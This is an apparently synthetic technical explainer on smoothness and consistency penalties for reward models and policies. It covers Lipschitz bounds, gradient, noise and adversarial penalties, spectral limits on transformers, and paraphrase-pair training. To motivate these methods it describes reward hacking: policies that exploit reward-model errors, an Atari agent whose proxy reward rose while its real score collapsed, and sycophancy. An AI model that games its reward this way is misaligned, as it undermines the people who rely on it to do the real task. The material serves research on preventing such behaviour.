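# Smoothness and consistency penalties for reward models and policies

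## Reward models, policies and what it means for them to be smooth

Smoothness and consistency penalties are terms that developers add to a machine-learning model's training objective so that its output changes little, or not at all, when its input changes in a way that should not matter. Developers can apply them to both reward models and policies. A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a behaviour or response, and developers use the scores to train a system or select among its outputs. A policy is a function that maps a situation or prompt to an action or response, or to probabilities over possible actions or responses. Chatbots and the controllers of walking robots are both policies.

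Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat to illustrate states, actions, rewards and policies. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off at 70°F or above. Reward models are for tasks where nobody can write down the reward so simply, such as producing a good summary or a tactful reply. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed learning what to achieve from a user's feedback, then learning how to achieve it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error towards higher reward. They assumed that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour.

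### Fitting a reward model

The simplest training data for a reward model are scored responses. Each record contains a prompt x, a response y and a score s. Training minimises the average of (r(x, y) − s)², where r(x, y) is the model's output.

Most reward models for language learn from comparisons instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from a public dataset of human feedback. Someone asks whether the system knows who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking recent sources, and the person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The record contains the prompt, both responses and which of them won, but no score. To get scores out of such records, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

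P(y beats y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y and y′ are two responses to the prompt x, and r(x, y) and r(x, y′) are their scores. P is the probability that a judge prefers y, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If y scores 0.2 higher, it is 0.55, and if y scores 2 higher, it is 0.88. Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) over the dataset, where y is the response the person chose, so the loss falls as the chosen response's lead over the other grows. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

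A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a small new one that outputs a single number. Its input is the full text of the prompt and response, so the score can depend on any feature of the wording, including features unrelated to quality.

### Training and selecting against the scores

With a reward model in hand, developers can train a policy to produce responses that score highly. The usual objective has two parts:

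maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

The policy in training is π, and π₀ is a reference policy, normally the same model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π's probabilities over responses have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Liu and colleagues describe this penalty as a safeguard, because without it the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model without a real gain in quality.

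Best-of-N sampling also uses the scores, but without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

Although their formulas can look alike, the KL term compares two policies on the same prompt, while a smoothness penalty compares one function's outputs on two different inputs. A policy can therefore stay very close to π₀ and still answer two wordings of the same question differently, if π₀ already did.

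### Smoothness as a bounded ratio

Informally, a function is smooth when small changes of input produce only small changes of output. Making this exact takes a distance on inputs, a distance on outputs, and a bound on their ratio. In the definition that Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, use, a function f is L-Lipschitz if every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

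D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′)

where d is the distance between inputs, D the distance between outputs, and L a fixed number. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of output change to input change. A smaller constant means a smoother function. For a reward model, D is simply the gap between two scores. For a robot's policy, d might be the gap between two sets of sensor readings and D the gap between two motor commands. For text there is no comparably obvious d.

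The constant also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the constant 100 times larger but doesn't change how the reward model ranks any pair of responses.

A global Lipschitz constant must hold for all pairs of inputs, while a local one need only hold for pairs inside a chosen region. Suppose the thermostat's output is the probability that the heater is on. Between 69.9°F and 70°F that probability drops from 1 to 0, a ratio of 10 per degree. Between 69.99°F and 70°F the ratio is 100 per degree, and it keeps growing as the gap shrinks, so no finite L covers the whole range. Between 50°F and 69°F the output never changes, so the local constant there is zero. The two constants can also differ greatly for neural networks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on the global constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers,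 but adds that the slopes near a particular input may be much gentler than such a bound suggests.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) relates the Lipschitz constant to the gradient, which makes the constant usable in training. The gradient is the vector of a function's slopes in each input direction. For a differentiable function that outputs a single number, on a convex domain (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the Lipschitz constant equals the gradient's maximum length. Keeping the gradient small near the training data therefore keeps the local constant small.

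Now set the input distance to zero. The inequality becomes D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · 0, so the two outputs must be equal, however large L is. This is invariance: the same output on two inputs. To declare that two wordings of an answer are equivalent is to place them at distance zero, and then no amount of disagreement between their scores is tolerable. (Strictly, a distance is zero only between a point and itself; mathematicians call a rule that allows zero between different points a pseudometric.)

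### A penalised loss, worked through

Penalties of this kind share one general form:

total loss = training loss + λ × disagreement

The training loss is whatever the model would minimise without the penalty, such as squared error against human scores. The disagreement term measures how much outputs differ between inputs that should be treated alike, and λ is the penalty weight. A smoothness penalty compares inputs that lie near each other, while a consistency penalty compares inputs that someone has declared equivalent or related by a known rule.

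Take an invented case. A reward model scores an answer 0.80, a paraphrase of that answer 0.50, and a rival answer 0.60. The original wording beats the rival and the paraphrase loses to it, so rewording alone reverses the preference. Suppose a human rater gave the original wording 0.70 and nobody rated the paraphrase. With squared differences and a penalty weight of 10, the loss is

(0.80 − 0.70)² + 10 × (0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.01 + 0.90 = 0.91

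If training moves both wordings to 0.65, the loss becomes

(0.65 − 0.70)² + 10 × (0.65 − 0.65)² = 0.0025 + 0 = 0.0025

and the answer now beats the rival in either wording. Two further outcomes help to show what the penalty does and does not do. The rival stays at 0.60 throughout.

| Original wording | Paraphrase | Training loss | Weighted penalty | Total | Which wordings beat the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
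| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | original only |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | original only |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 | both |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 | neither |

If the reward model scores the original wording 0.70 and the paraphrase 0.50, it fits its label perfectly, but the preference still flips. The training loss doesn't include the paraphrase, so only the penalty affects the paraphrase's score. If both wordings score 0.55, the penalty is zero, but the answer loses to the rival both times. The penalty rewards only agreement, so the label is needed to set the right value. In this example the two together are enough, because the sum of the training loss and the penalty reaches its minimum, zero, when both wordings score 0.70.

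The weight sets the relative importance of the two terms. At 10, a disagreement of 0.10 adds as much to the loss as a labelling error of about 0.32. If the weight is too high, the reward model may learn to give every response the same score, which would avoid the penalty but make the model useless for ranking. Chen and colleagues describe the same trade-off for neural networks in general, where too much regularisation harms performance on the main task.

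Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) show this kind of flip in *reWordBench*, where a leading reward model reverses its preference after a few words are changed. They also train their own reward model with a loss of the form used above.

### Why smoothness is wanted

Optimising against a reward model tends to find the errors that raise the score. Reward hacking means gaining a high score by exploiting such errors instead of doing the intended task. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that maximising a learned reward can lead to reward hacking only if some bad output scores higher than the truly best output. One such output is enough if the optimiser finds it.

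Best-of-N sampling tends to select responses that the reward model overestimates. Suppose 64 wordings are equally good, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. A wording picked at random has an average error of zero, but the top-scoring wording is overestimated by about 0.23 on average. If the candidates differed in quality, an overestimate of that size could rank a response above a better one whose score was accurate. Training a policy can have a worse effect, because it changes which responses are generated. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation pushes the policy towards kinds of output that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial marks of quality come to dominate the score.

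Leike and colleagues reproduce an early demonstration from Atari games, in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward the model assigned to the agent rose while the agent's actual game score collapsed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this pattern, in which the proxy score rises while independently assessed performance falls, as the working sign of over-optimisation. It warns that this sign misses some cases, because an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the score without changing quality.

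Smoothness can help with part of this problem. If equally good wordings must receive nearly equal scores, the scores vary less and errors affect selection less. But smoothness may not correct an error that all the wordings share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. If the score rises gradually with each added sentence, the reward model may be smooth and still overrate long explanations.

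A policy needs smoothness for a different reason, which is that its inputs in use always differ slightly from those in training. Engineers often train robots in simulation, where masses and friction are only approximately right, and Chen and colleagues note that performance drops when the policy moves to hardware. A policy whose commands jump at a slight change in a sensor reading is poorly suited to controlling a legged robot. For a language model, the change is more often a typing error, a different phrasing or an irrelevant remark. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view even when it is wrong, is also sensitivity to a change of this kind. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" has changed the prompt but not the correct answer, so a consistency penalty could treat the two prompts as equivalent.

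A model should not ignore every remark added to a prompt. "I'm ten years old" ought to change how it explains something. Counting the characters changed doesn't settle which changes matter either, since "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by only one. Wu and colleagues used a language model to write their paraphrases, and they concede that they had no strict guarantee of equivalence, only some small-scale manual checks. They also observe that putting quotation marks around a response preserves its meaning but arguably worsens its style, which might justify a lower score.

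The penalty is calculated the same way whether or not the two inputs deserve similar scores. If the "paraphrase" in the worked example had been a subtly false answer that deserved its 0.50, the loss would still have been 0.91, and training would still have pulled the two scores together. The formula doesn't determine which inputs count as similar, so the evidence for these penalties has to show who decides that and how anyone would find out if they were wrong.

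## The penalties written out

Each kind of penalty implies a rule for which inputs count as similar, even if the rule doesn't appear in its formula. A developer who chooses a penalty because it takes little compute or is easy to code is also choosing that rule. In the formulas below, f is a reward model or a policy, x is an input, and R is the disagreement term that λ multiplies in the total loss.

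### Penalising the slope

The gradient-norm penalty grows with the slope of f at the training inputs. For a function with a single output, such as a reward model, a common form is

R = average over x of ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient with respect to the input (not the weights) and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Chen and colleagues put a penalty of this kind on a critic, a network that predicts how much reward a policy will go on to collect from a given state. They square the sum of the absolute slopes instead of the length, and on two simulated benchmark tasks they use a weight of 0.001.

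One training step goes as follows.

1. Run f on a batch of inputs and compute the ordinary loss.
2. Differentiate the output of f with respect to the input, which gives ∇f(x), and compute R.
3. Differentiate the ordinary loss plus λR with respect to the weights, and update them.

Step 3 takes the most computation because R already contains a derivative, which the program has to differentiate again. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, call this double back-propagation and consider it very inefficient for networks such as BERT, an early language model. The computation also grows with the number of outputs. A chatbot gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and each probability has its own gradient. The penalty is therefore more practical for reward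 models and critics, which output one number, than for chatbots.

The gradient penalty counts inputs as similar when they are close in the input's own coordinates, and it covers only the immediate neighbourhood of each training point. The thermostat policy jumps at 70°F and is flat everywhere else, so the penalty is zero at every other temperature even though the policy has no finite Lipschitz constant. A neural network seldom jumps so abruptly, but it can be flat at the training inputs and steep between them.

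The penalty also assumes that the true function is smooth. Chen and colleagues justify theirs by results showing that the true values are Lipschitz when the reward, the policy and the environment's dynamics are. They admit that real dynamics often break this condition, because impacts change a robot's state suddenly. They therefore penalise slopes locally and set no global limit.

### Adding random noise

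The random-neighbour penalty tries out a small change instead of computing a derivative:

R = average over x and δ of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

Here δ is a noise vector whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. At each step the program draws δ, runs f on x and on x + δ, squares the difference between the outputs, and updates the weights to reduce the total loss. Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *ARCH*, count two forward passes (computations of the output) and one backward pass (a computation of derivatives) for a method of this type, compared with one of each in ordinary training. The backward pass takes longer than usual because it runs through both copies of the network.

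For small noise and a single output, this is the gradient penalty in another form. A first-order approximation gives f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · δ. Squaring that produces a term for each coordinate and a cross term for each pair of coordinates. The cross terms average to zero because the coordinates of δ are independent, and each squared coordinate averages to σ², which leaves

R ≈ σ² · ‖∇f(x)‖²

without any double differentiation.

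Engineers had long trained networks on noisy inputs while keeping the original labels. Hua and colleagues point out that this implicitly adds a penalty with a second-derivative term that can be negative, which can draw training towards unwanted solutions. The squared difference between the network's outputs on the noisy and clean inputs can't be negative, and it needs no label because the clean output serves as the target.

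They also tested where noise ends up inside a network. In a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, another early language model, a disturbance shrank quickly in the lower layers but became erratic in higher ones, around layers 14 to 20. Versions of the model that were steadier under noise tended to be more accurate, though a correlation among fine-tuned models doesn't show that the steadiness caused the accuracy. Hua and colleagues responded by penalising the change at every layer above the noise as well as at the output. (Penalties on internal activations have since found another use, in training language models to ignore irrelevant cues.)

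Plain noise is equally likely in every direction, and most directions lead to points that no real input occupies. In a second version, Hua and colleagues find about ten nearest neighbours of each input representation and draw noise only in the directions of those neighbours. Two inputs now count as similar if the network's representation of words places them close together. Such representations can place "hot" near "cold" because the two words appear in similar sentences, so neighbours may not mean the same thing.

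### Searching for the worst neighbour

Random noise may miss the one small change that matters. The worst-case-neighbour penalty looks for it:

R = average over x of the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r, of D(f(x + δ), f(x))

where r is the allowed radius and D the output distance. This is the penalty of virtual adversarial training, a method Miyato and colleagues introduced for learning from partly labelled data. It is "virtual" because the model's own output stands in for the missing label. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, brought the penalty to the fine-tuning of pre-trained language models.

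Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so SMART approximates it with an inner search:

1. Start from x plus a tiny random perturbation. At x itself the disagreement is zero, its lowest possible value, so the slope there is zero as well and gives no direction.
2. Compute the gradient of the disagreement with respect to the perturbed input.
3. Move the perturbed input in the direction that raises the disagreement, then pull back any coordinate that has left the allowed range.
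4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as planned, add λ times the final disagreement to the loss, and update the weights.

Jiang and colleagues run the search step only once. They allow each coordinate to move by up to 10⁻⁵ and try penalty weights of 1, 3 and 5. The coordinate with the steepest slope takes a step of 10⁻³, a hundred times the allowed range, so in practice one step moves every coordinate with a non-negligible slope to the edge of the range.

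Words are discrete, so the search can't nudge a sentence along a gradient as it can an image. No word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". SMART instead perturbs the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a language model's first layer produces from the tokens. Those numbers can change by any amount, so the search adds δ to them and runs the rest of the network on the result.

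The perturbed embeddings usually don't correspond to any sentence. The penalty smooths the model in a tiny region around each training text. It doesn't compare the text with its paraphrases, which may change nearly every token and so lie far away. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg can move a text's embedding less than a harmless rewording does.

SMART improved accuracy on ordinary test data, but the smoothness penalty was not the only cause. The method has a second component, which discourages each update from changing the model's outputs on the same inputs, much as the KL term does in policy training. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with both components, with each one alone and with neither. On MNLI, a large benchmark about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 84.5% with neither, 84.8% with the second component alone, 85.4% with the smoothness penalty alone and 85.6%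 with both. On RTE, a similar task with only 2,500 training examples, accuracy was 63.5% with neither, 70.8% with the second component alone, 71.2% with the smoothness penalty alone and 71.2% with both. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the components complement each other, but on RTE either one alone produced nearly all of the gain. This suggests that much of the gain came from restraining fine-tuning on a small dataset, which either component can do.

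Each search step adds a forward and a backward pass. Zuo and colleagues reduced this computation by reusing each perturbation for several rounds through the data. Training a large translation model took about 176 GPU hours with their method and 576 with SMART. The ordinary model scored 29.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Training with random noise scored 29.4, and both SMART and the reused perturbations scored 29.8. SMART also scored higher than random noise on five of six smaller translation tasks, by at most 0.3 points. The search therefore seems to improve translation, and reusing its perturbations works as well as recomputing them.

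Hua and colleagues argue that the worst case is the wrong target because real data rarely vary in that direction, and that training against such extremes can harm performance on clean inputs. They use random noise instead and report better results than SMART on classification and question answering. However, their method also penalises the intermediate layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using noise rather than searching for the worst case.

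### One function under three penalties

A function with two inputs makes the relation between these penalties exact. Let f(x) = 3a + 0.1b, and let the radius be 0.1.

The gradient is (3, 0.1) everywhere. Its squared length is 3² + 0.1² = 9.01, and its length is about 3.002.

The worst change of length 0.1 is along the gradient, which is almost entirely in the direction of a. It moves the output by 0.1 × 3.002 ≈ 0.300, so the squared change is 0.01 × 9.01 = 0.0901.

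A random change of the same length is δ = 0.1 · (cos θ, sin θ), with every angle θ equally likely. The resulting squared change is 0.01 · (3 cos θ + 0.1 sin θ)². Since cos² θ and sin² θ each average one half and cos θ sin θ averages zero, the expected squared change is 0.01 × 9.01 / 2 = 0.04505, half the worst case.

In d dimensions (d is now the number of coordinates, not a distance), the half becomes 1/d. The squared coordinates of a random direction add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the expected squared change is r² · ‖∇f‖² / d, while the worst is r² · ‖∇f‖². A text of 20 tokens with 768 numbers per token has 15,360 dimensions, so the average squared effect of a random change is 15,360 times smaller than that of the worst change of the same length. This agrees with the earlier formula, σ² · ‖∇f‖², because noise with a fixed σ in every coordinate has an average squared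 length of dσ², and putting that in place of r² cancels the d.

For a linear function, the penalties differ only in scale, and a larger λ makes up for it. They differ by more than scale when f bends or jumps. At 69.9°F, the thermostat's gradient penalty is zero. Noise spread evenly between −0.2 and +0.2 degrees switches the heater off a quarter of the time, so the expected squared change is 0.25, and the worst change within 0.2 degrees gives 1. A gradient-based search for the worst change could miss the jump because the slope is zero. At 69.5°F, all three penalties are zero.

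Their similarities matter more for reward models. The table compares the original function with two alternatives, one that ignores b and one that relies less on a.

| Function | Squared gradient norm | Worst squared change | Expected squared change, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 0.1b | 9.01 | 0.0901 | 0.04505 |
| 3a | 9.00 | 0.0900 | 0.04500 |
| a + 0.1b | 1.01 | 0.0101 | 0.00505 |

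Suppose *a* measures whether an answer is correct and *b* measures how much it flatters the user. Removing all reliance on flattery lowers each penalty by about 0.1%, while cutting the reliance on correctness to a third lowers each by 89%. All three penalties mainly discourage use of whichever input the function relies on most, even when that input is the right one to use, and only the ordinary training loss counteracts this.

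The result also depends on units, because choosing the scale of each input sets the similarity measure. If the developer switches to units that make every value of a 100 times larger, the coefficient of a becomes 0.03 and the penalties fall mainly on b.

### Limits built into the network

Developers can also restrict the weights so that f can't be steep anywhere. The basic tool is the spectral norm of a weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) gives the standard rule for simple networks: if the functions between layers are 1-Lipschitz, as many common ones are, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its spectral norms. For example, two layers with norms 2 and 3 give a constant of at most 6. The true constant may be much lower, because the direction one layer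 stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm, which keeps the norm close to 1. The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the direction the matrix stretches most dominates. This adds little computation to training. Spectral normalisation isn't strictly a penalty, because it limits the norm whatever the data are and has no λ to tune.

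*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares seven ways to hold the norms down. For a matrix whose stretch factors in three directions (its singular values) are 4, 3 and 0.5, with a target of 1, spectral normalisation shrinks them all in proportion, to 1, 0.75 and 0.125. Spectral capping reduces only those above the target, giving 1, 1 and 0.5. The paper's "soft cap" approximates this with a polynomial, which is quicker to compute. A "spectral hammer" resets only the largest, giving 1, 3 and 0.5, so the norm is still 3 and the limit isn't guaranteed.

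#### Why transformers resist

Most language models, and therefore most reward models for text, are transformers, whose central operation is dot-product self-attention. For each token, this operation multiplies the token's query vector with every token's key vector, converts the products into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors. Kim and colleagues proved that it has no global Lipschitz constant, so the product rule fails for it.

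The proof is easy to follow when each token is a single number and all the learned factors are 1. A token with value 0 gives equal weight to all tokens, so its output is their mean. For N tokens, the slope of that output with respect to the token is the variance of the tokens plus 1/N. The slope is 67 for tokens 0, 10 and −10, and 6,667 for 0, 100 and −100. When the other tokens are further apart, a smaller move away from 0 is enough to shift nearly all the weight to one of them. The tokens can be any distance apart, so the slope has no upper limit.

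*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) restricts the inputs to a bounded region, where attention is Lipschitz, and argues that this restriction matters little in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. Kim and colleagues had noted the same workaround, with the drawback that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the range of the inputs. Luo and colleagues add that the known bounds also grow with sequence length. A finite constant may therefore exist but be too large to rule anything out.

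Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product in attention with a negative squared distance and required queries and keys to share their weights. Their version has a global Lipschitz constant, but the bound on it still rises with sequence length. The later LipsFormer also changed the normalisation layers and residual connections. A residual connection adds a block's output to its input, so even a 1-Lipschitz block can double the network's constant, and twelve such blocks could multiply it by 4,096.

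Newhouse and colleagues combined several remedies. They replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, rescaled the attention products, removed layer normalisation and capped every weight matrix after each update. On a small dataset of Shakespeare's text their transformer performed well with a bound below 2. On internet text, with 145 million parameters, the bound and the accuracy of next-token prediction pulled hard against each other:

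| Largest weight norm allowed | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| no limit, ordinary design | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful in practice. The real constant may be far lower, since the calculation multiplies the worst cases of all the layers together. Newhouse and colleagues found a hint of this when they measured activations on one large batch. The largest internal activation was 160 in the bounded model and 148,480 in the ordinary one. They also compared two small image classifiers that had the same 45% accuracy but bounds of 15.2 and about 7,619. The one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger adversarial changes to the images.

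The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affected the bounds. Newhouse and colleagues got smaller bounds at equal performance with Muon, whose updates have a limited spectral norm. With such updates, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, keeps the norm of every matrix below a fixed ceiling. The two effects balance when the norm is 1 divided by the strength of the decay. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) multiplies these ceilings into a computable bound for a whole network. But the ceilings can be high: a decay of 0.1 allows a norm of 10 per matrix, so the bound for 24 matrices in a row is 10²⁴. In *Musec* (2026), the norms of a small language model climbed to between 300 and 400 with plain Muon, and clipping inside the optimiser held them below 10. That is a large improvement for the stability of training, which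 was the purpose of the clipping, but over many layers it still leaves a very loose bound on the output.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, designed each layer as a small downhill step on a convex (bowl-shaped) function. A short enough step never moves two points further apart, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz by construction. They also proved that such transformers can approximate any function that obeys the same limits on a bounded domain. The constant of 1 applies when one token, the query, changes and the rest of the context stays fixed. For changes in the context, they guarantee only a finite constant that depends on the domain and the number of layers. This second constant is the relevant one for a reward model, because a paraphrase changes the context.

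Certification shows the same gap. A certificate proves that no input change within a given radius alters a classifier's decision. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales certified image classifiers to a billion parameters, but it avoids attention because attention "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control", and uses other design ideas from the transformer era. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such work, reports no known transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image model.

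Smoothness in inputs means the output changes little when the input changes and the weights stay fixed. Flatness in parameters means the output or loss changes little when the weights change and the input stays fixed. Newhouse and colleagues explain that the two are linked because changing an early layer's weights changes the inputs to later layers, but training for flat parameters doesn't by itself bound how much a reward model's score changes when an answer is reworded.

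### Penalties on generated pairs

The paired penalty drops geometric distance. Someone supplies variants of each input, and the penalty compares the outputs on each pair:

R = average over pairs (x, x′) of D(f(x), f(x′))

The variant x′ might be a paraphrase, as in the reward model of Wu and colleagues, or the same question with the user's opinion added. If each pair is weighted by how similar its members are and D is the squared difference, this is a graph Laplacian penalty. When a known rule relates the correct outputs for x and x′, the penalty compares f(x′) with the output the rule predicts. For example, a policy should output mirror-image commands when the robot is in a mirror-image position.

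The developer first generates the variants, often with a language model, and checks as many as the budget allows. Each training step then draws some pairs, runs f on both members, and adds λR to the loss. Training needs no inner search, so it takes about as much extra work as training with random noise. The rest of the extra work is in producing and checking the pairs beforehand.

Applied to f(x) = 3a + 0.1b, with pairs that differ only in flattery (b), this penalty does not reduce the reliance on correctness (a). A difference of 0.1 in b gives a squared change of (0.1 × 0.1)² = 0.0001, which training can reduce only by shrinking the coefficient of b. But if the generator also alters a in some of the pairs by mistake, the penalty on those pairs is up to 900 times larger for a change of the same size, and training will weaken the reliance on correctness too. The penalty also covers only the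 listed pairs, so two paraphrases that nobody generated can still receive very different scores.

#### How to measure the difference in output

The usual penalty for a reward model is the squared difference between two scores. Like the Lipschitz constant, it depends on the scale of the scores, but it grows with the square of that scale, so the developer has to change λ whenever they rescale the scores.

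A policy outputs probabilities, and there the squared difference nearly ignores rare actions. Suppose a small change of prompt raises the probability of a harmful action from 0.0001 to 0.01. The squared differences, summed over "harmful" and "not harmful", come to about 0.0002. The KL divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P · log(P / Q)

with P as the new probabilities and Q as the old, comes to about 0.036, because it responds to the hundredfold ratio. KL isn't symmetric, and it has no upper limit when Q gives almost no probability to something that P considers likely. SMART uses the sum of both directions for classification and the squared difference for single scores.

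The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M, and takes the mean of KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). It is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, so a single extreme pair can't dominate a batch. For the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), KL is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other, and Jensen–Shannon is 0.10. Because the values differ this much, a developer who switches measures has to choose λ again.

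#### Freezing one side

The penalty can reduce any of these distances by moving either output towards the other. For the answer that scored 0.80 in its original wording and 0.50 as a paraphrase, the two scores meet at 0.65 if the penalty acts alone and both are equally free to move. If the program treats the 0.80 as a constant, the paraphrase's score rises to 0.80. Treating an output as a constant this way is called a stop-gradient. The program computes the output on x as usual but passes no derivative of the penalty back through it.

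Developers freeze one side when they trust it more. Suppose a chatbot gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia, but only 0.40 when the user says they think it is Sydney. A penalty that acts on both sides could reduce the gap partly by making the chatbot less sure of Canberra on the plain question. If the plain answer is frozen, the penalty pushes only on the answer to the altered prompt. Freezing a side also avoids the penalty's backward pass through it.

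The target is not completely fixed, because both outputs come from the same weights and an update meant for one can shift the other. Saving the plain answers before training prevents this drift. In either case, the penalty trains the chatbot to match the plain answer, whatever it is. If the plain answer had been Sydney, training would have made the chatbot give Sydney more consistently.

| Family | Disagreement term | Extra cost in training | Which inputs count as similar |
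|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | ‖∇f(x)‖² | differentiating a derivative | points immediately around x, in the input's own coordinates |
| Random neighbour | ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² with random δ | one forward pass and a longer backward pass | points at a typical noise distance from x, usually in all directions alike |
| Worst-case neighbour | largest D(f(x + δ), f(x)) with ‖δ‖ ≤ r | one forward and one backward pass per search step | every point within r of x; for text, in embedding space |
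| Limit built into the network | none; a cap on each weight matrix | estimating or capping spectral norms | all pairs of inputs, in proportion to their distance |
| Generated pairs | D(f(x), f(x′)) | one forward pass and a longer backward pass, plus producing the variants | only the pairs on the list |

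## Mathematical results on what smoothness guarantees and what it costs

A smoothness penalty discourages policies that react sharply to changes in their inputs, which helps only if some of the remaining policies are good. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) proved that good policies remain whenever the environment is smooth. They focused on cooperating agents, such as the traffic lights at neighbouring junctions, but the theorems also hold for a single agent.

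### Smooth policies in smooth environments

In their setting, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a) between −1 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1−γ). The value V(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same total when the agent starts with action a.

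The environment is smooth if, for every action and every pair of states,

|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| ≤ L_r · d(s, s′)

‖P(·|s, a) − P(·|s′, a)‖₁ ≤ L_P · d(s, s′)

Here P(·|s, a) gives the probability of each next state, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences in probability. This sum is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. A policy is smooth with constant L_π if its action probabilities satisfy the same kind of inequality.

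In such an environment, the Q-function of any policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most

L_Q = L_r + γL_P / (1−γ)

The bound follows from comparing the same action in two nearby states. The immediate rewards differ by at most L_r · d. The probabilities of the next states differ by at most L_P · d, and no future return exceeds 1/(1−γ); together these give the other term. If the policy is also smooth, V has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_Q + L_π/(1−γ), where the added term accounts for the different actions the policy may take in the two states. With L_r = L_P = 1, L_Q is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so the bound weakens as the agent looks further ahead. Chen and colleagues relied on a result of this type when they penalised the slope of a critic.

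The best policy can still change abruptly where two actions are tied, as the thermostat does at 70°F, because it always takes the action with the highest Q. Bukharin and colleagues replace this switch with a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(η · Q*(s, a)). Here Q* is the best policy's Q-function, and η controls how strongly the softmax favours the top action. Q* changes gradually with the state, so the probabilities do too. With |A| actions and η = log|A| / ε, the softmax policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) compared with the best policy, and its Lipschitz constant is at most |A| log|A| · L_Q / ε. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the bound on the Lipschitz constant.

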